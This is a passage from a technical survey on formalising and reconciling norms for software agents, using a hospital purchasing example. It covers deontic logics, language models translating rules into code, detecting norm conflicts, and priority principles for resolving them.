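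Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas proved that deciding whether a norm follows from a set of norms is co-NP-complete in all four original input/output logics and in four variants used to reason about causes. A computer can quickly check a counterexample showing that a norm doesn't follow, but to show that a norm does follow, it may have to rule out every possible counterexample. With 30 yes-or-no facts, there are 2^30 combinations, or about a billion.

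This is often manageable in practice. Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas translate the question into a single formula of moderate size, for which fast solvers exist. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025) uses a similar approach in a program called rio, which also handles constrained versions and computes a finite summary of everything obligatory in a given situation. Priorities between norms make the problem harder. Sun proved that one prioritised version is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a class probably harder than co-NP.

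Reasoning in propositional defeasible logic takes far less computation. Michael Maher proved in 2001 that a program can compute all the conclusions of a rule set in time proportional to the set's size, and later work extended this result to versions with obligations and reparation chains. The rules can't contain variables, so a program first has to copy each rule for every order, but two rules and 1,000 orders make only 2,000 copies.

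This speed comes with weaker reasoning. Defeasible logic can't combine a rule for road transport with another for air transport to draw a conclusion about a parcel known only to go by one or the other. Much of the difficulty of input/output logic comes from allowing arbitrary formulas as conditions and obligations, which the hospital's norms hardly need.

How much computation the event calculus needs depends mainly on the record of events. If the record is complete and in order, and the agents and actions come from a fixed list, a program can replay it in polynomial time, or store the current state and update it after each event. If the order of some events is unknown, the program may have to consider a huge number of orderings. A late message from the carrier could cause this problem on a small scale.

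### How well language models translate rules

Writing formal rules by hand is slow. An experienced coder manages four or five pages a day, according to anecdotal reports cited by Horner and colleagues. Coders also formalise the same text differently. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders separately formalised the same parts of the Australian Copyright Act. Only about 3% of their rules matched in meaning, compared with 26% to 53% when they agreed on a vocabulary beforehand. So when a language model's rules are scored against a coder's version, the score depends a good deal on which coder wrote it.

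Horner and colleagues compared several models' translations of an Australian telecommunications code with 52 rules written by experts. The models labelled every obligation, prohibition and permission correctly, but they often got the conditions wrong. GPT-4o's most precise run produced 36 rules, of which 29 fully matched an expert rule, just over half of the experts' total. Other set-ups found up to 69% of the experts' rules but produced more that were counted as mistakes. Some of those were rules that the text supported and the experts had left out.

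Inconsistent naming was a less visible problem. For a complaint that a company can resolve within 15 days, the experts always used one term, while the models switched between variants such as "resolveIn15Days" and "resolvedBy15Days". A reasoning program treats these variants as unrelated. If a model wrote "pay_in_3_days" in N1 and "late_payment" in N6, with no rule to connect them, the program would never conclude that anyone owed the surcharge, although each rule would look fine on its own.

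More structured instructions may help. Zin and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to translate 20 rules from German court decisions about solid white lines into the programming language Prolog. It got 12 right when it had 19 examples to imitate, and 15 when it instead had to extract the parts of the rule and describe the traffic scene before writing any code. A difference of three rules could be chance. Rewriting the rules in semi-formal English first gave 11 correct translations, which suggests that clearer wording alone was not enough.

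A program that a model writes from a set of rules can run normally and still return a wrong answer. In *DeonticBench*, Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) had models write Prolog programs from statutes or company policies and the facts of a case, then checked the programs' answers. Many of the failures were of this kind. On a set of difficult cases, the best score for US federal tax was 44.4%. For airline baggage fees, the model o3 scored 90.8% with worked examples and 18.5% without. In the housing cases that three strong models failed on every attempt, more than 90% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule, while in the baggage cases most were numerical. The error rate on a typical purchasing policy would probably be lower, because Dou and colleagues chose difficult cases and the scores also include mistakes in reading the facts.

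*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports four attempts at translation with a single model from January 2024. People accepted three as correct and noticed the errors only while writing the paper. One had dropped a time limit. The fourth worked, but it had merged a constitutive norm into the rule that relied on it, a mistake that keeping c1 separate avoids. Four attempts with an old model don't give a useful error rate, but they show how easily a reviewer can miss such errors.

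*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) proposes an automatic check that doesn't need an expert's version for comparison. A model translates a rule into logic, back into English, and into logic again, and a solver tests whether the two formal versions are equivalent. On 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 passed 45% to 67% of the time. When a model also diagnosed and redid the faulty step, the pass rate rose to 79% to 95%.

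A rule can pass this test and still be wrong. If a model drops a condition in the first step, the later steps cannot recover it, and the two formal versions will still agree. A separate language check flagged a change of meaning in about 16% of the rules that passed, although that check makes mistakes too. The rules that no repair fixed often had exceptions, nested "and" and "or" conditions, numerical thresholds that depend on something else, or concepts missing from the predefined vocabulary. N2 has both an exception and a threshold.

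Some disagreements arise because the text leaves something unstated, rather than from translation errors. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, asked whether statements followed from clauses in real confidentiality agreements. One clause covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". A lawyer would take this to include spoken information, but strictly that conclusion follows only with the added premise that speech is a form of disclosure. When five models translated such clauses into logic and a solver determined whether the statements followed, accuracy ranged from 42% to 75%. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 48%. Some models did better when they evaluated the formulas themselves, but they sometimes gave answers that the solver did not support. The word "reveal" in N4 would raise the same difficulty.

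Newer models probably make fewer of these errors, but the number that remain is harder to determine because the answer keys are debatable. According to *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026), earlier evaluations used official code, calculators, other people's encodings or a single official outcome, and none compared formal rules with independent records of real outcomes across different versions of a law.

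The alternative is to skip the translation and let a model apply the text directly. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), frontier models did this perfectly on 43 fairly simple scenarios, but their accuracy fell sharply when the legislation had exceptions to exceptions. When language models helped write the rules and a solver applied them, the results matched those of the benchmark's formal rules in all 225 scenarios. This tests consistency more than correct interpretation, but it suggests a sensible division of labour. A model can draft the hospital's rules, and a person can test them on cases with known answers, such as a payment on day two, a payment on day four, and a delivery that a porter signed for.

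### Which formalism suits which job

Defeasible deontic logic is probably the best default for rules that an agent applies many times a day. It is fast, it handles exceptions and late payments, and its rules stay close enough to the original text for a lawyer to review them. The hospital could use it for N1 and N6, with ordinary code to supply the totals and dates.

The event calculus is better when the system has to establish who was allowed or able to do what at a particular moment. If the seller claims that the surcharge is due and the hospital replies that only a porter signed, the system can use a record of events and powers to settle the dispute. Rules in the event calculus take more work to write, because the designer has to specify how every relevant event changes the norms.

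Input/output logic is suited to analysing a set of norms before it is deployed. A designer can use it to work out what follows from the norms in a given situation, and whether the answer changes if obligations can trigger further obligations. The calculation may be slow, but at this stage nobody needs the result immediately.

Standard deontic logic remains useful for simple specifications in which violations cannot occur, such as a spending limit when the ordering system blocks every order that would exceed it. Once the hospital has to deal with a late payer, it needs one of the other formalisms.

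## Finding rules that conflict

Once the hospital's norms are written in a formal notation, a program can search them for conflicts. Most people could find the clashes between N2 and N3 and between N4 and N5 by reading six short sentences, but hardly anyone could find the conflicts among 200 norms from several departments that way.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a conflict. The survey *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems* (Santos, Zahn and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a situation in which fulfilling one norm violates another. An obligation and a prohibition on the same act clearly qualify. A permission and a prohibition are less clear, because an agent that never uses the permission violates nothing. Some researchers therefore call the first pair a conflict and the second an inconsistency, while others reverse the terms.

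On one view, only the first pair is a real conflict, because norms conflict only when an agent cannot comply with both. *A functional taxonomy of normative conflict* (1987) rejects this test as inadequate and proposes that norms conflict when one interferes with the intended functioning of another. This broader definition seems right for some of the hospital's purposes. If one rule permits the buyer agent to place a €14,000 order and another forbids it, the agent can comply with both by ordering nothing, but the prohibition makes the permission useless.

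### Three kinds of overlap

Every norm has a scope, meaning the agents, acts and times it covers. The legal scholar Alf Ross (1959), in *On Law and Justice*, distinguished three kinds of conflict by how the two scopes overlap:

- **Total-total:** The scopes are the same, so an agent can never follow one norm without breaking the other. If the finance department banned payments in the first three days after delivery, the ban would contradict N1 every time.
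- **Total-partial:** One scope lies inside the other. If the carrier is a third party and the recipient is the buyer, the seller can never follow N5 without breaking N4. But N4 also covers disclosures to journalists or competitors, which N5 does not require.
- **Intersection:** The scopes overlap, but each also covers cases that the other does not. N2 and N3 both cover emergency orders that nobody has approved. N2 also covers large routine orders, and N3 also covers emergency orders with approval.

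The kind of conflict affects the remedy. For example, preferring the more specific norm gives a clear answer only in total-partial conflicts.

*A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) calls three such kinds of overlap direct, indirect and intersecting. Santos and colleagues use "direct" and "indirect" differently in their survey. They call a conflict direct if a program can find it by comparing the two norms, and indirect if the program also needs knowledge about the setting. A ban on all orders above €10,000 and a duty to place one particular order for €14,000 would be a total-partial conflict, but a direct one in the survey's sense.

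### Comparing two norms step by step

Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman (2008), in *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems*, test a prohibition against an obligation or permission in three steps:

1. **Match the acts.** The program uses unification, a method that looks for values of the variables that make two expressions identical. For example, order(X, 500) and order(morphine, Y) match if X is morphine and Y is 500, but order(X, 500) never matches cancel(X, 500). The agents and their roles have to match as well.
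2. **Combine the constraints.** A constraint solver checks whether any values satisfy the limits in both norms.
3. **Compare the times.** The periods in which the norms are active must overlap.

If the pair passes all three steps, the program reports a conflict. In one of their examples, a norm obliges an agent to deploy a sensor on a grid where X is between 10 and 50 and Y is between 5 and 45. Another norm forbids deploying it where X is between 5 and 60 and Y is between 15 and 40. The acts match, and both norms apply where X is between 10 and 50 and Y is between 15 and 40. (The paper prints 60 as the upper limit for X, a slip that a solver would not make.)

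N2 and N3 need some preparation, because this method does not cover conditional norms such as "when stock falls below two days' supply, order 500 doses". A separate rule has to add the obligation to the list of norms in force when stock runs low. Suppose this happens at 03:00. In a simplified notation, where T is the total and A records whether a human has approved the order, the two norms are:

```
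N3: obliged(buyer, order(500, T1, A1))     T1 = 14,000             03:00–04:00
N2: forbidden(buyer, order(Q2, T2, A2))    T2 > 10,000, A2 = no    always
```

The acts match if Q2 is 500, T1 equals T2 and A1 equals A2. The solver then looks for a total that is both €14,000 and above €10,000, and for an approval status that both norms cover. It finds a solution with A = no, since N3 applies with or without approval. The periods overlap from 03:00 to 04:00, so the program reports a conflict for unapproved orders during that hour.

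The notation doesn't show all the work needed to write the norms. In English, N2 is about committing money and N3 is about ordering doses. To write both as norms about orders, a programmer had to know that an order commits the hospital to pay and that a dose costs €28.

### Conflicts that need background knowledge

The conflict between N4 and N5 depends even more on what the programmer knows. Unification fails at once, because N4 forbids the seller to "reveal" an identity while N5 obliges it to "give" a name and address, and these are different symbols. The program needs three more facts:

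- The carrier is a third party.
- The recipient is the buyer.
- Giving somebody a buyer's name reveals the buyer's identity to them.

From these facts and N5, the program can derive an obligation to reveal the buyer's identity to a third party, which N4 forbids. Whether the first fact holds is partly a legal question. If the contract treats the carrier as part of the seller's business, there is no conflict. A constitutive norm should therefore define who counts as a third party before anyone runs the checker.

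Vasconcelos and colleagues use domain axioms to link an act to its parts, side effects or consequences. In their main example, one norm obliges a commander to evacuate stranded aid workers and another forbids flying helicopters in bad weather. The two norms name different acts, but an axiom breaks evacuation down into gathering intelligence, flying a helicopter to the area and lifting the people out, so the program finds an obligation to fly that conflicts with the ban. The program can also follow a chain of several axioms to find a conflict.

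Delegation can also create an indirect conflict. If the buyer agent passes the emergency order to another agent that has a €5,000 limit, the obligation conflicts with a prohibition that never applied to the buyer agent.

The calculus from 2024 relies on a similar principle called inheritance, which comes from standard deontic logic. If one act necessarily involves another, an obligation to do the first implies an obligation to do the second. This does not hold for prohibitions, since a ban on evacuating people does not forbid gathering intelligence. But Vasconcelos and colleagues' definition passes all three types of norm down to the parts of an act. A program that followed it literally would report a conflict between a ban on evacuation and a duty to gather intelligence, although an agent could comply with both.

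The definition also expands only the first norm in a pair, so a program has to test both orders. It finds the conflict between N4 and N5 only when it starts with N5.

Some norms require a state of affairs without specifying how to achieve it. *Detecting Normative Indirect Conflicts* (Zahn and Silva, 2015) extended an earlier checker to conflicts between norms on different states, and between a norm on a state and a norm on an act. Suppose N3 required the hospital to have two days' supply at all times and did not mention orders. The checker could find the conflict with N2 only if it were given the fact that the hospital replenishes its stock by ordering.

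### Design time and run time

A designer can find the conflict between N4 and N5 before the system starts, because it arises with every shipment to a buyer through an outside carrier. The designer can also see from the norms that N2 and N3 could conflict, but an actual conflict depends on whether somebody can approve the order within the hour.

Belchior and da Silva (2017), in *Detection of Runtime Normative Conflict in Multi-Agent Systems based on Execution Scenarios*, look for conflicts of this kind at design time. Their approach uses execution scenarios to find conflicts that depend on the order of events. The hospital could try three scenarios:

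- Stock runs low at 14:00, a manager approves the order at 14:20, and the agent places it at 14:25. The agent complies with both norms.
- Stock runs low at 03:00 and nobody answers the phone. By 04:00 the agent must have violated N2 or N3.
- Stock runs low at 03:00, the agent places the order at 03:50, and a manager approves it at 04:10. The agent has violated N2, unless approval after the fact counts.

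The first and third scenarios contain the same types of event in a different order. The third also shows that N2 fails to specify when approval has to come.

Scenarios help only with sequences that somebody has thought of, and a complete guarantee against conflicts may take too much computation. Santos and colleagues report that Gaertner and colleagues proved in 2007 that it does for one model of norms, by translating the model into Petri nets, a standard way of representing processes that run in parallel. A system therefore also needs to check for conflicts while it runs.

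The run-time check has less to do because it can concentrate on what has changed. When N3's obligation comes into force at 03:00, the program only has to compare it with the other norms in force. It should do this immediately and look ahead to the deadline, so that any warning comes at 03:00, with an hour left to find a manager, rather than at 03:59, when it would be almost useless.

### How many combinations there are

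Six norms make 15 pairs, and 200 norms make 19,900. If each comparison takes a millisecond, a program can check all 19,900 pairs in about 20 seconds, or about 40 seconds if it tests each pair in both orders.

But some conflicts involve three or more norms. Suppose the hospital reads N2 as a limit on each order. The buyer agent could then comply with N3 at night by placing two €7,000 orders of 250 doses each. Now suppose the hospital adds a norm that allows only one order per medicine per day. The agent can comply with any two of these norms, but not with all three unless somebody approves a larger order. A program that compares norms only in pairs would not find this conflict.

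A set of 200 norms contains 1,313,400 groups of three, and checking them all is still manageable, at about 22 minutes. But the total number of subsets, of all sizes, doubles with each added norm, and for 200 norms it is about 1.6 × 10^60.

A solver can take all the norms that apply in a given situation and look for a course of action that satisfies them all. If there is none, it can narrow the set down to a few norms that clash. The search may still be slow in the worst case, and the designer has to repeat it for every relevant situation, but this is far better than checking every subset of the norms one by one.

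### What existing methods cover

Santos and colleagues classify 28 papers on detecting conflicts. All 28 methods can find direct conflicts, and 18 can find at least some indirect ones. About half are meant to be used before the system starts. Most of the methods whose complexity the survey could analyse run in linear or polynomial time, but several papers leave out parts of their algorithms, so readers cannot confirm their claims from the text alone.

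The methods differ in what they compare. The program OnCheckIn passes norms down through a description of an organisation. In its university example, a permission that applies to the whole university reaches an institute, then the institute's professors, and finally a professor called John. If another norm forbids John to do the same thing, the program can then compare the two norms directly. This would help the hospital if some of its norms applied to all purchasing agents and others only to the pharmacy's.

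Fenech, Pace and Schneider instead turn contracts into an automaton, a simple abstract machine that accepts the sequences of actions satisfying them. A conflict appears as a state in which the only option left is to violate a contract. Unlike the three-step test, which always needs one of the two norms to be a prohibition, their method can also find two obligations to do things that exclude each other, such as accepting and returning the same parcel.

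OWL-POLAR, a framework for writing and checking policies, tries to construct a situation in which two norms would conflict, then uses an existing program to check whether that situation is logically consistent. It can also find idle norms, which never have any effect. In the worst case, the method requires a very large amount of computation.

The survey identifies two large gaps. All the methods it covers for detecting conflicts compared norms only in pairs, although later checkers have begun to test several norms together. Every method for indirect conflicts also relied on the designer to declare how acts, agents and states are related. If the designer forgets to declare that the carrier is a third party, none of these methods can find the conflict between N4 and N5.

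Taking the relationships from an existing source can reduce this work. In 2016, Santos and Viviane Torres da Silva used WordNet, a database of relations between English words, to identify indirect conflicts. Such a database can connect "buy" with "purchase", but it contains nothing about the hospital's carrier.

A language model could probably suggest many of the missing facts, including that a carrier is usually a third party. It could also read the norms in English and list the conflicts, but if it lists three among 200 norms, there may be more, because nothing guarantees that it considered every pair. It would be safer for the model to propose background facts, a person to confirm them, and a solver to search for conflicts. The solver's result is only as complete as the facts and the formal norms, but it covers all the combinations it was meant to cover.

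### False alarms and missed conflicts

A reported conflict is a false alarm if an agent can comply with both norms. The sensor example may be one. The conflict is real if the first norm requires a sensor at every position in its area. But if the norm requires only one sensor anywhere in the area, the agent can choose X = 20 and Y = 10, which the ban does not cover. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that obligations normally leave the agent this kind of choice, but for simplicity their method treats a norm as applying to every value.

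NoA, an agent architecture that Martin Kollingbaum and Timothy Norman introduced in 2004, handles this better because it examines the agent's plans. It distinguishes cases where every plan for fulfilling an obligation is consistent with the other norms, where at least one plan is, and where none is. A conflict is unavoidable only in the last case, so the overlap between N2 and N3 would count as harmless in the afternoon, when a manager is available.

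A checker also raises false alarms if it ignores the conditions of norms. It might report a conflict between paying exactly €14,000 and paying exactly €14,280, even though the buyer owes the higher amount only after violating N1.

False alarms are easy to notice because somebody has to deal with each one. If 5% of the 19,900 pairs raised a false alarm, a reviewer would have to read 995 of them and might well overlook the real conflicts mixed in with them. At run time, a false alarm could block a legitimate order or wake a manager unnecessarily.

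Missed conflicts are more dangerous because they go unreported. Besides missing facts, a common cause is probably the inconsistent naming that Horner and colleagues observed, since unification cannot match "order" with "purchase".

A missed conflict may later appear in the system's records as a violation that looks just like disobedience. To tell the two apart, an investigator has to work out which norms were in force and whether the agent could have complied with all of them. The conflict may also leave the agent doing nothing, or it may stay hidden. For example, a seller could give buyers' names to carriers for years before anybody noticed that this violated N4.

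Designers can estimate how many conflicts a checker misses by adding known conflicts, perhaps 20, to a copy of the norms and counting how many it finds. These might include some that require background knowledge and some that involve three norms. Adding pairs that look contradictory but are compatible, such as N1 and N6, would measure false alarms. The same test works for a language model, but designers should repeat it with different wordings and norm orders, since either could change the model's answers.

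## Deciding which rule prevails

A checker can report that N2 and N3 conflict, but the buyer agent still needs to know what to do at three in the morning. Lawyers settle many such conflicts with three priority principles, and designers of software agents have borrowed all three:

- **Lex superior:** The norm from the higher authority prevails.
- **Lex specialis:** The more specific norm prevails.
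- **Lex posterior:** The later norm prevails.

The first principle protects the chain of command, while the other two are guesses about what an issuer wanted. Someone who writes a rule for a special case has presumably thought about that case, and someone who contradicts an old rule has presumably changed their mind. The philosopher John Horty illustrates specificity with the rules "don't eat with your fingers" and "if you are served asparagus, eat it with your fingers". The second is recognizable as an exception to the first even if we don't know who made the rules or when.

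N5 prevails over N4 on two of the three principles. It is later, and it is more specific because it covers only disclosures to the carrier, while N4 covers disclosures to any third party. The third principle, authority, favors neither norm because both have the same issuer.

The case for N3 over N2 is weaker. The issuer is again the same, and neither norm is more specific, since their scopes only partly overlap, so only the date favours N3. But the issuer may have forgotten about N2 when writing N3, and could easily have lifted the spending limit for emergencies explicitly. A designer may reasonably decide that the date alone does not justify spending €14,000, and refer the case to a person.

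### Narrowing one of the norms

One way to apply a priority is to rewrite the losing norm. Vasconcelos and colleagues narrow its scope until it no longer overlaps with the prevailing norm and leave the rest in force.

In the sensor example, the obligation covers positions where X is between 10 and 50 and Y is between 5 and 45. A position lies outside this area if it breaks at least one of the four limits, so the program narrows the prohibition by making four copies of it and adding the opposite of one limit to each: X < 10, X > 50, Y < 5 and Y > 45. The original prohibition covered only positions where Y is between 15 and 40, so the last two copies can never apply and the program discards them. The remaining two ban the sensor from a strip on either side of the obligation's area.

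If N3 prevails, the same method turns N2 into two prohibitions, where Q is the quantity, T the total and A the approval:

```
N2a: forbidden(buyer, order(Q, T, A))     T > 10,000, A = no, Q ≠ 500
N2b: forbidden(buyer, order(Q, T, A))     T > 10,000, A = no, T ≠ 14,000
```

An unapproved order of 500 doses for €14,000 escapes both. An unapproved order of 600 doses for €16,800 violates both.

This narrowing adds limits to a norm but doesn't change its dates. The exception to N2 would therefore outlast the emergency, and the agent could place the same order without approval a month later. To prevent this, the system has to remove N3's obligation when its hour ends and undo the narrowing it caused. Vasconcelos and colleagues do this by keeping a history of the norms. The program restores the set of norms from before the obligation arrived, then adds all the later norms again one by one.

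The designer writes policies that determine which norm to narrow. A policy for lex posterior narrows the norm with the earlier date, and one for lex superior narrows the norm whose authority has the lower role. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe lex specialis but don't formalise it. If no policy covers a pair, the program narrows the new norm, which is the opposite of lex posterior. N3 would then oblige the agent to place an approved order within the hour. The two norms would no longer formally conflict, but the agent still couldn't comply if nobody answered the phone.

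The number of copies can also grow quickly. If a new norm conflicts with ten existing norms that have four limits each, narrowing the new norm every time may produce 4^10 copies, or about a million. Narrowing the existing norms instead produces at most 40 copies if the new norm also has four limits. Vasconcelos and colleagues consider the worst case unlikely in practice.

### A proof in defeasible logic

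Defeasible logic leaves the norms as they are and applies the priorities each time somebody asks what an agent must do, so there is nothing to undo later. The conflict between N4 and N5 can be written with one fact, three rules and one priority:

```
f1: carrier(k)
c2: carrier(X) ⇒ third_party(X)
n4: third_party(X) ⇒ [F] reveal_buyer(X)
n5: carrier(X) ⇒ [O] reveal_buyer(X)
n5 > n4
```

The constant k stands for the seller's carrier, and reveal_buyer(X) means telling X who the buyer is. The program proves that the seller must tell the carrier as follows:

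1. carrier(k) holds, because it is a fact.
2. third_party(k) holds by c2 and line 1, since no rule supports the opposite.
3. n5 applies, by line 1, and supports [O] reveal_buyer(k).
4. n4 applies too, by line 2, and supports [F] reveal_buyer(k), which is incompatible with line 3.
5. n5 is superior to n4, so it defeats the objection in line 4.
6. No other rule supports the prohibition, so the program concludes [O] reveal_buyer(k).

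If the program tries to prove the prohibition instead, it gets as far as n4, but the proof fails because it has no superior rule to counter n5.

For a journalist j, by contrast, third_party(j) is a fact but the program can't prove carrier(j), so n5 doesn't apply and n4 prevails. N5 therefore works as an exception to N4 without changing N4 itself.

Without the last line of the rule set, n4 and n5 would block each other, and the program would conclude neither that the seller must tell the carrier nor that it mustn't. This cautious result can be dangerous if other software treats the lack of a conclusion as permission. Suppose the designer sets no priority between N2 and N3, and the ordering system accepts any order that the program can't prove to be forbidden. The system would then accept the €14,000 order because the conflict is unresolved. The designer should make the program report separately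 when two applicable rules block each other, so that the system can pass the case to a person.

### Arguments that attack each other

A fixed list of priorities helps little if people disagree about the list. Researchers in artificial intelligence and law often model such disagreements as arguments, using a framework that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. The framework records only which arguments attack which, not what they are about. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another. It is admissible if it is conflict-free and attacks every argument that attacks one of its members. An admissible set is preferred if no larger admissible set contains it.

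Suppose argument A is that the agent must order because of N3, and argument B is that it mustn't because of N2. They attack each other, so there are two preferred sets, {A} and {B}, and the framework doesn't decide between them. If we add argument C, that a manager approved the order at 03:20, then C attacks B and nothing attacks C, so {A, C} is the only preferred set. Without C, a priority can decide between A and B by cancelling the weaker argument's attack on the stronger one.

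Opponents can attack an argument at different points. *An Argumentation-Based Legal Reasoning Approach for DL-Ontology* (2022) distinguishes three kinds of attack, which the finance department could use against the emergency order:

- It can rebut the conclusion, by arguing from N2 that the agent mustn't order.
- It can undercut the use of the norm, by arguing that N3 doesn't apply to a medicine with a good substitute.
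- It can undermine a premise, by pointing out that the stock count missed a shelf.

The same paper ties every norm to a legal principle, which gives the designer another basis for ranking norms. N2 might rest on careful use of money and N3 on the safety of patients. Ranking those two principles is still hard, but it takes into account the reasons for the norms, which ranking by date does not.

Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor went further and made the ranking itself open to argument. In *A Dialectical Model of Assessing Conflicting Arguments in Legal Reasoning*, the system derives priorities from rules, and other rules can defeat those priorities. Their system fits Dung's format, as *Defeasible Logic Programming* points out, but its proofs are dialogues in which one side puts forward an argument and has to answer every attack on it.

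In the hospital, the pharmacy might argue that the agent must order because of N3, and the finance department might reply with N2. The pharmacy could answer that N3 prevails under lex posterior, the priority rule that favors the later norm. The finance department could then cite a priority rule from the hospital's own policy, which says that a spending limit gives way only to a norm that mentions it, and N3 doesn't. If the hospital ranks its own policy above lex posterior, the pharmacy has no further reply and N2 prevails. If it ranks neither above the other, neither side can justify its conclusion.

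This is closer to how lawyers work than a fixed ranking is, and it records why one norm prevailed. But someone has to write down the priority rules, and they may not be enough to settle a dispute.

### Colouring the conflict graph

With many norms, a program may have to settle a whole network of conflicts at once. Joyce (2020), in *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring*, a master's dissertation, draws each norm as a point and joins two points with a line if the norms conflict. The method then works in four steps:

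1. Colour the points so that no line joins two of the same colour. All the norms of one colour are then compatible with each other.
2. Score each colour by how often its norms win against conflicting norms, according to whichever priority principle the designer has chosen.
3. Keep the norms of the colour with the highest score, and add any other norm that conflicts with none of them.
4. In the most advanced version, go through the remaining colours in order of score and narrow their norms to fit those already kept, instead of dropping them.

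Joyce proves that the set kept in step 3 is always admissible in Dung's sense. The most advanced version needs on the order of n³ steps for n norms, or about 8 million for 200 norms. This count treats each narrowing as a single step, so it leaves out the growth in copies that Vasconcelos and colleagues found.

An admissible set can still contain the wrong norms, as the hospital's six norms show. The only conflicts are between N2 and N3 and between N4 and N5, so two colours are enough. If N3 and N5 get the same colour, that colour wins both conflicts by date, and the method keeps N3 and N5. But the method lets the program break ties arbitrarily, so it may just as well group N2 with N5 and N3 with N4. Each colour then wins one conflict and loses one. If the program picks the colour shared by N2 and N5, it keeps N2 over N3, although the designer asked for the later norm to prevail. Separating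 unconnected conflicts before colouring them would solve the problem in this case, but in a connected network a colour can still win overall while including norms that ought to lose.

The dissertation's formulas also need checking before anyone copies them. The text defines lex posterior as giving priority to the more recent norm, but the printed formula gives it to the earlier one. The formula for lex specialis gives priority to the norm with fewer conditions, which would forbid Horty's diner to pick up the asparagus.

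Joyce tested only the versions without narrowing, on sets of 16 norms with random conflicts and an arbitrary ranking. These versions kept about as many norms as an earlier method that looked for the largest conflict-free set. Adding compatible norms in step 3 increased the number kept but not the importance score. The number of norms kept doesn't show whether the program kept the important ones.

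### A use of lex specialis that settles no conflict

All these methods take the priority principles as given. In *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, Taylor Olson, Roberto Salas-Damian and Kenneth Forbus derive two of them, specificity and date, from a simpler idea about how norms on general acts relate to norms on specific acts. They mention lex superior but don't model it.

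The calculus distinguishes what a person has said from what a program may infer the person wants. By the inheritance principle, an obligation extends to more general acts and also holds in more specific circumstances, such as at night. A prohibition extends to more specific acts, so someone who mustn't cook mustn't cook vegetables.

A statement that an act is optional implies that more general acts are not forbidden and that more specific acts are not obligatory.

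The calculus expresses these inferences as default rules, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980. A default rule lets a program draw a conclusion unless its information contradicts the rule's assumptions. A later contrary statement can therefore block the inference. An obligation loses its force if the same person later forbids the act, or a more general one, or declares it optional. But if the person later requires or allows something more specific than what a prohibition covers, the prohibition gets an exception for it and otherwise stays in force.

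Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus argue that "you must cook on Monday" does not conflict with "you cannot cook vegetables in the morning". The obligation to cook doesn't imply an obligation to cook vegetables, because cooking anything else would satisfy it. The usual analysis treats the rules as conflicting over cooking vegetables on Monday morning and applies lex specialis, which favours the ban. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus call lex specialis a "red herring" in such cases. They prove that there is also no conflict between a general permission and a narrower prohibition, or between a general obligation and a rule that makes a narrower act optional.

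The opposite arrangement, a general prohibition with a narrower obligation, produces a real conflict, which this calculus resolves by date. A later obligation creates an exception to the prohibition, while a later prohibition cancels the obligation completely. N5 is an obligation that is narrower and later than the prohibition N4, so the calculus gives the same answer as the lawyers, that the seller must tell the carrier where to deliver.

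If the dates were reversed and N4 were the later norm, the calculus would cancel N5, but lawyers commonly hold that a later general law doesn't override an earlier special one. The asparagus case has the same problem. Suppose a host first says to eat asparagus with your fingers and later says not to eat with your fingers. Under the calculus, the guest may no longer eat the asparagus that way, though most people would probably still treat the first instruction as an exception. The proofs therefore show only that some uses of lex specialis settle no real conflict, not that specificity never matters.

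The difference arises partly because the calculus tracks one person's changing wishes, and the latest statement is good evidence of what that person now wants. Horty was more concerned with legal theory and treated norms as an unordered set.

The calculus also forbids the emergency order, although N3 is later than N2. When a prohibition and an obligation only partly overlap, the prohibition governs the overlap regardless of which norm is later, because the agent can satisfy the obligation in some other way. This reasoning holds in the afternoon, when the agent can get approval and then order, but not at night, when it can't. If the designer adds the fact that any order placed at that hour will lack approval, N3's act falls entirely within N2's ban. The conflict then has the same structure as the one between N4 and N5, and the later norm, N3, prevails instead.

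### Forbidden or permitted by default

The calculus does not determine whether an act is permitted if nobody has said anything about it, but an agent needs to know before it acts. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, therefore require the designer to choose a default. Under default prohibition, an act is forbidden unless the program can prove it is permitted, and under default permission, an act is permitted unless the program can prove it is forbidden.

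When a norm or a fact is missing, default prohibition blocks harmless acts and default permission lets harmful ones through. Olson and colleagues recommend default prohibition for sensitive acts, such as sharing personal information, and default permission for simple acts, such as walking. The hospital could use default prohibition for patients' and buyers' data. The better default for purchasing is less clear. Under default permission, the buyer agent could spend €9,000 on office chairs because no norm forbids it, but somebody would have to list everything the agent may buy if purchases were prohibited by default.

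The system treats norms as guard rails. Once the agent has chosen a plan, the program checks whether the plan is allowed. For this purpose an obligation counts as a permission, so N3 would never make the buyer agent place an order. It could only help to justify an order that the agent already meant to place. The rules for settling conflicts are simple enough to fit in a small table:

| What the prohibition covers | Permission is later | Prohibition is later |
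|---|---|---|
| Everything the permission covers | The permission creates an exception | The prohibition cancels the permission |
| Only part of what the permission covers | The prohibition wins on the overlap | The prohibition wins on the overlap |

A permission therefore prevails only if it is later than the prohibition and covers only cases that the prohibition also covers. In one of the paper's examples, a woman called Karli first says that her health conditions must be shared with her children and later says not to share her medical records, so her children can no longer learn about her health. If she instead says that her records may be shared but that nobody should tell her husband about her prescriptions, he learns nothing about them, whichever statement came first.

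These rules allow the seller to give the carrier the buyer's name, because N5 is later than N4 and lies within it. They block the emergency order, because N2 covers only part of what N3 covers. Both results match those of the 2024 calculus, but permissions imply more in the newer system. There, a permission to share medical records extends to each kind of record unless a prohibition prevents this, whereas in the older calculus a permission to cook does not determine whether cooking vegetables is allowed.

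### Testing the rules in dialogue

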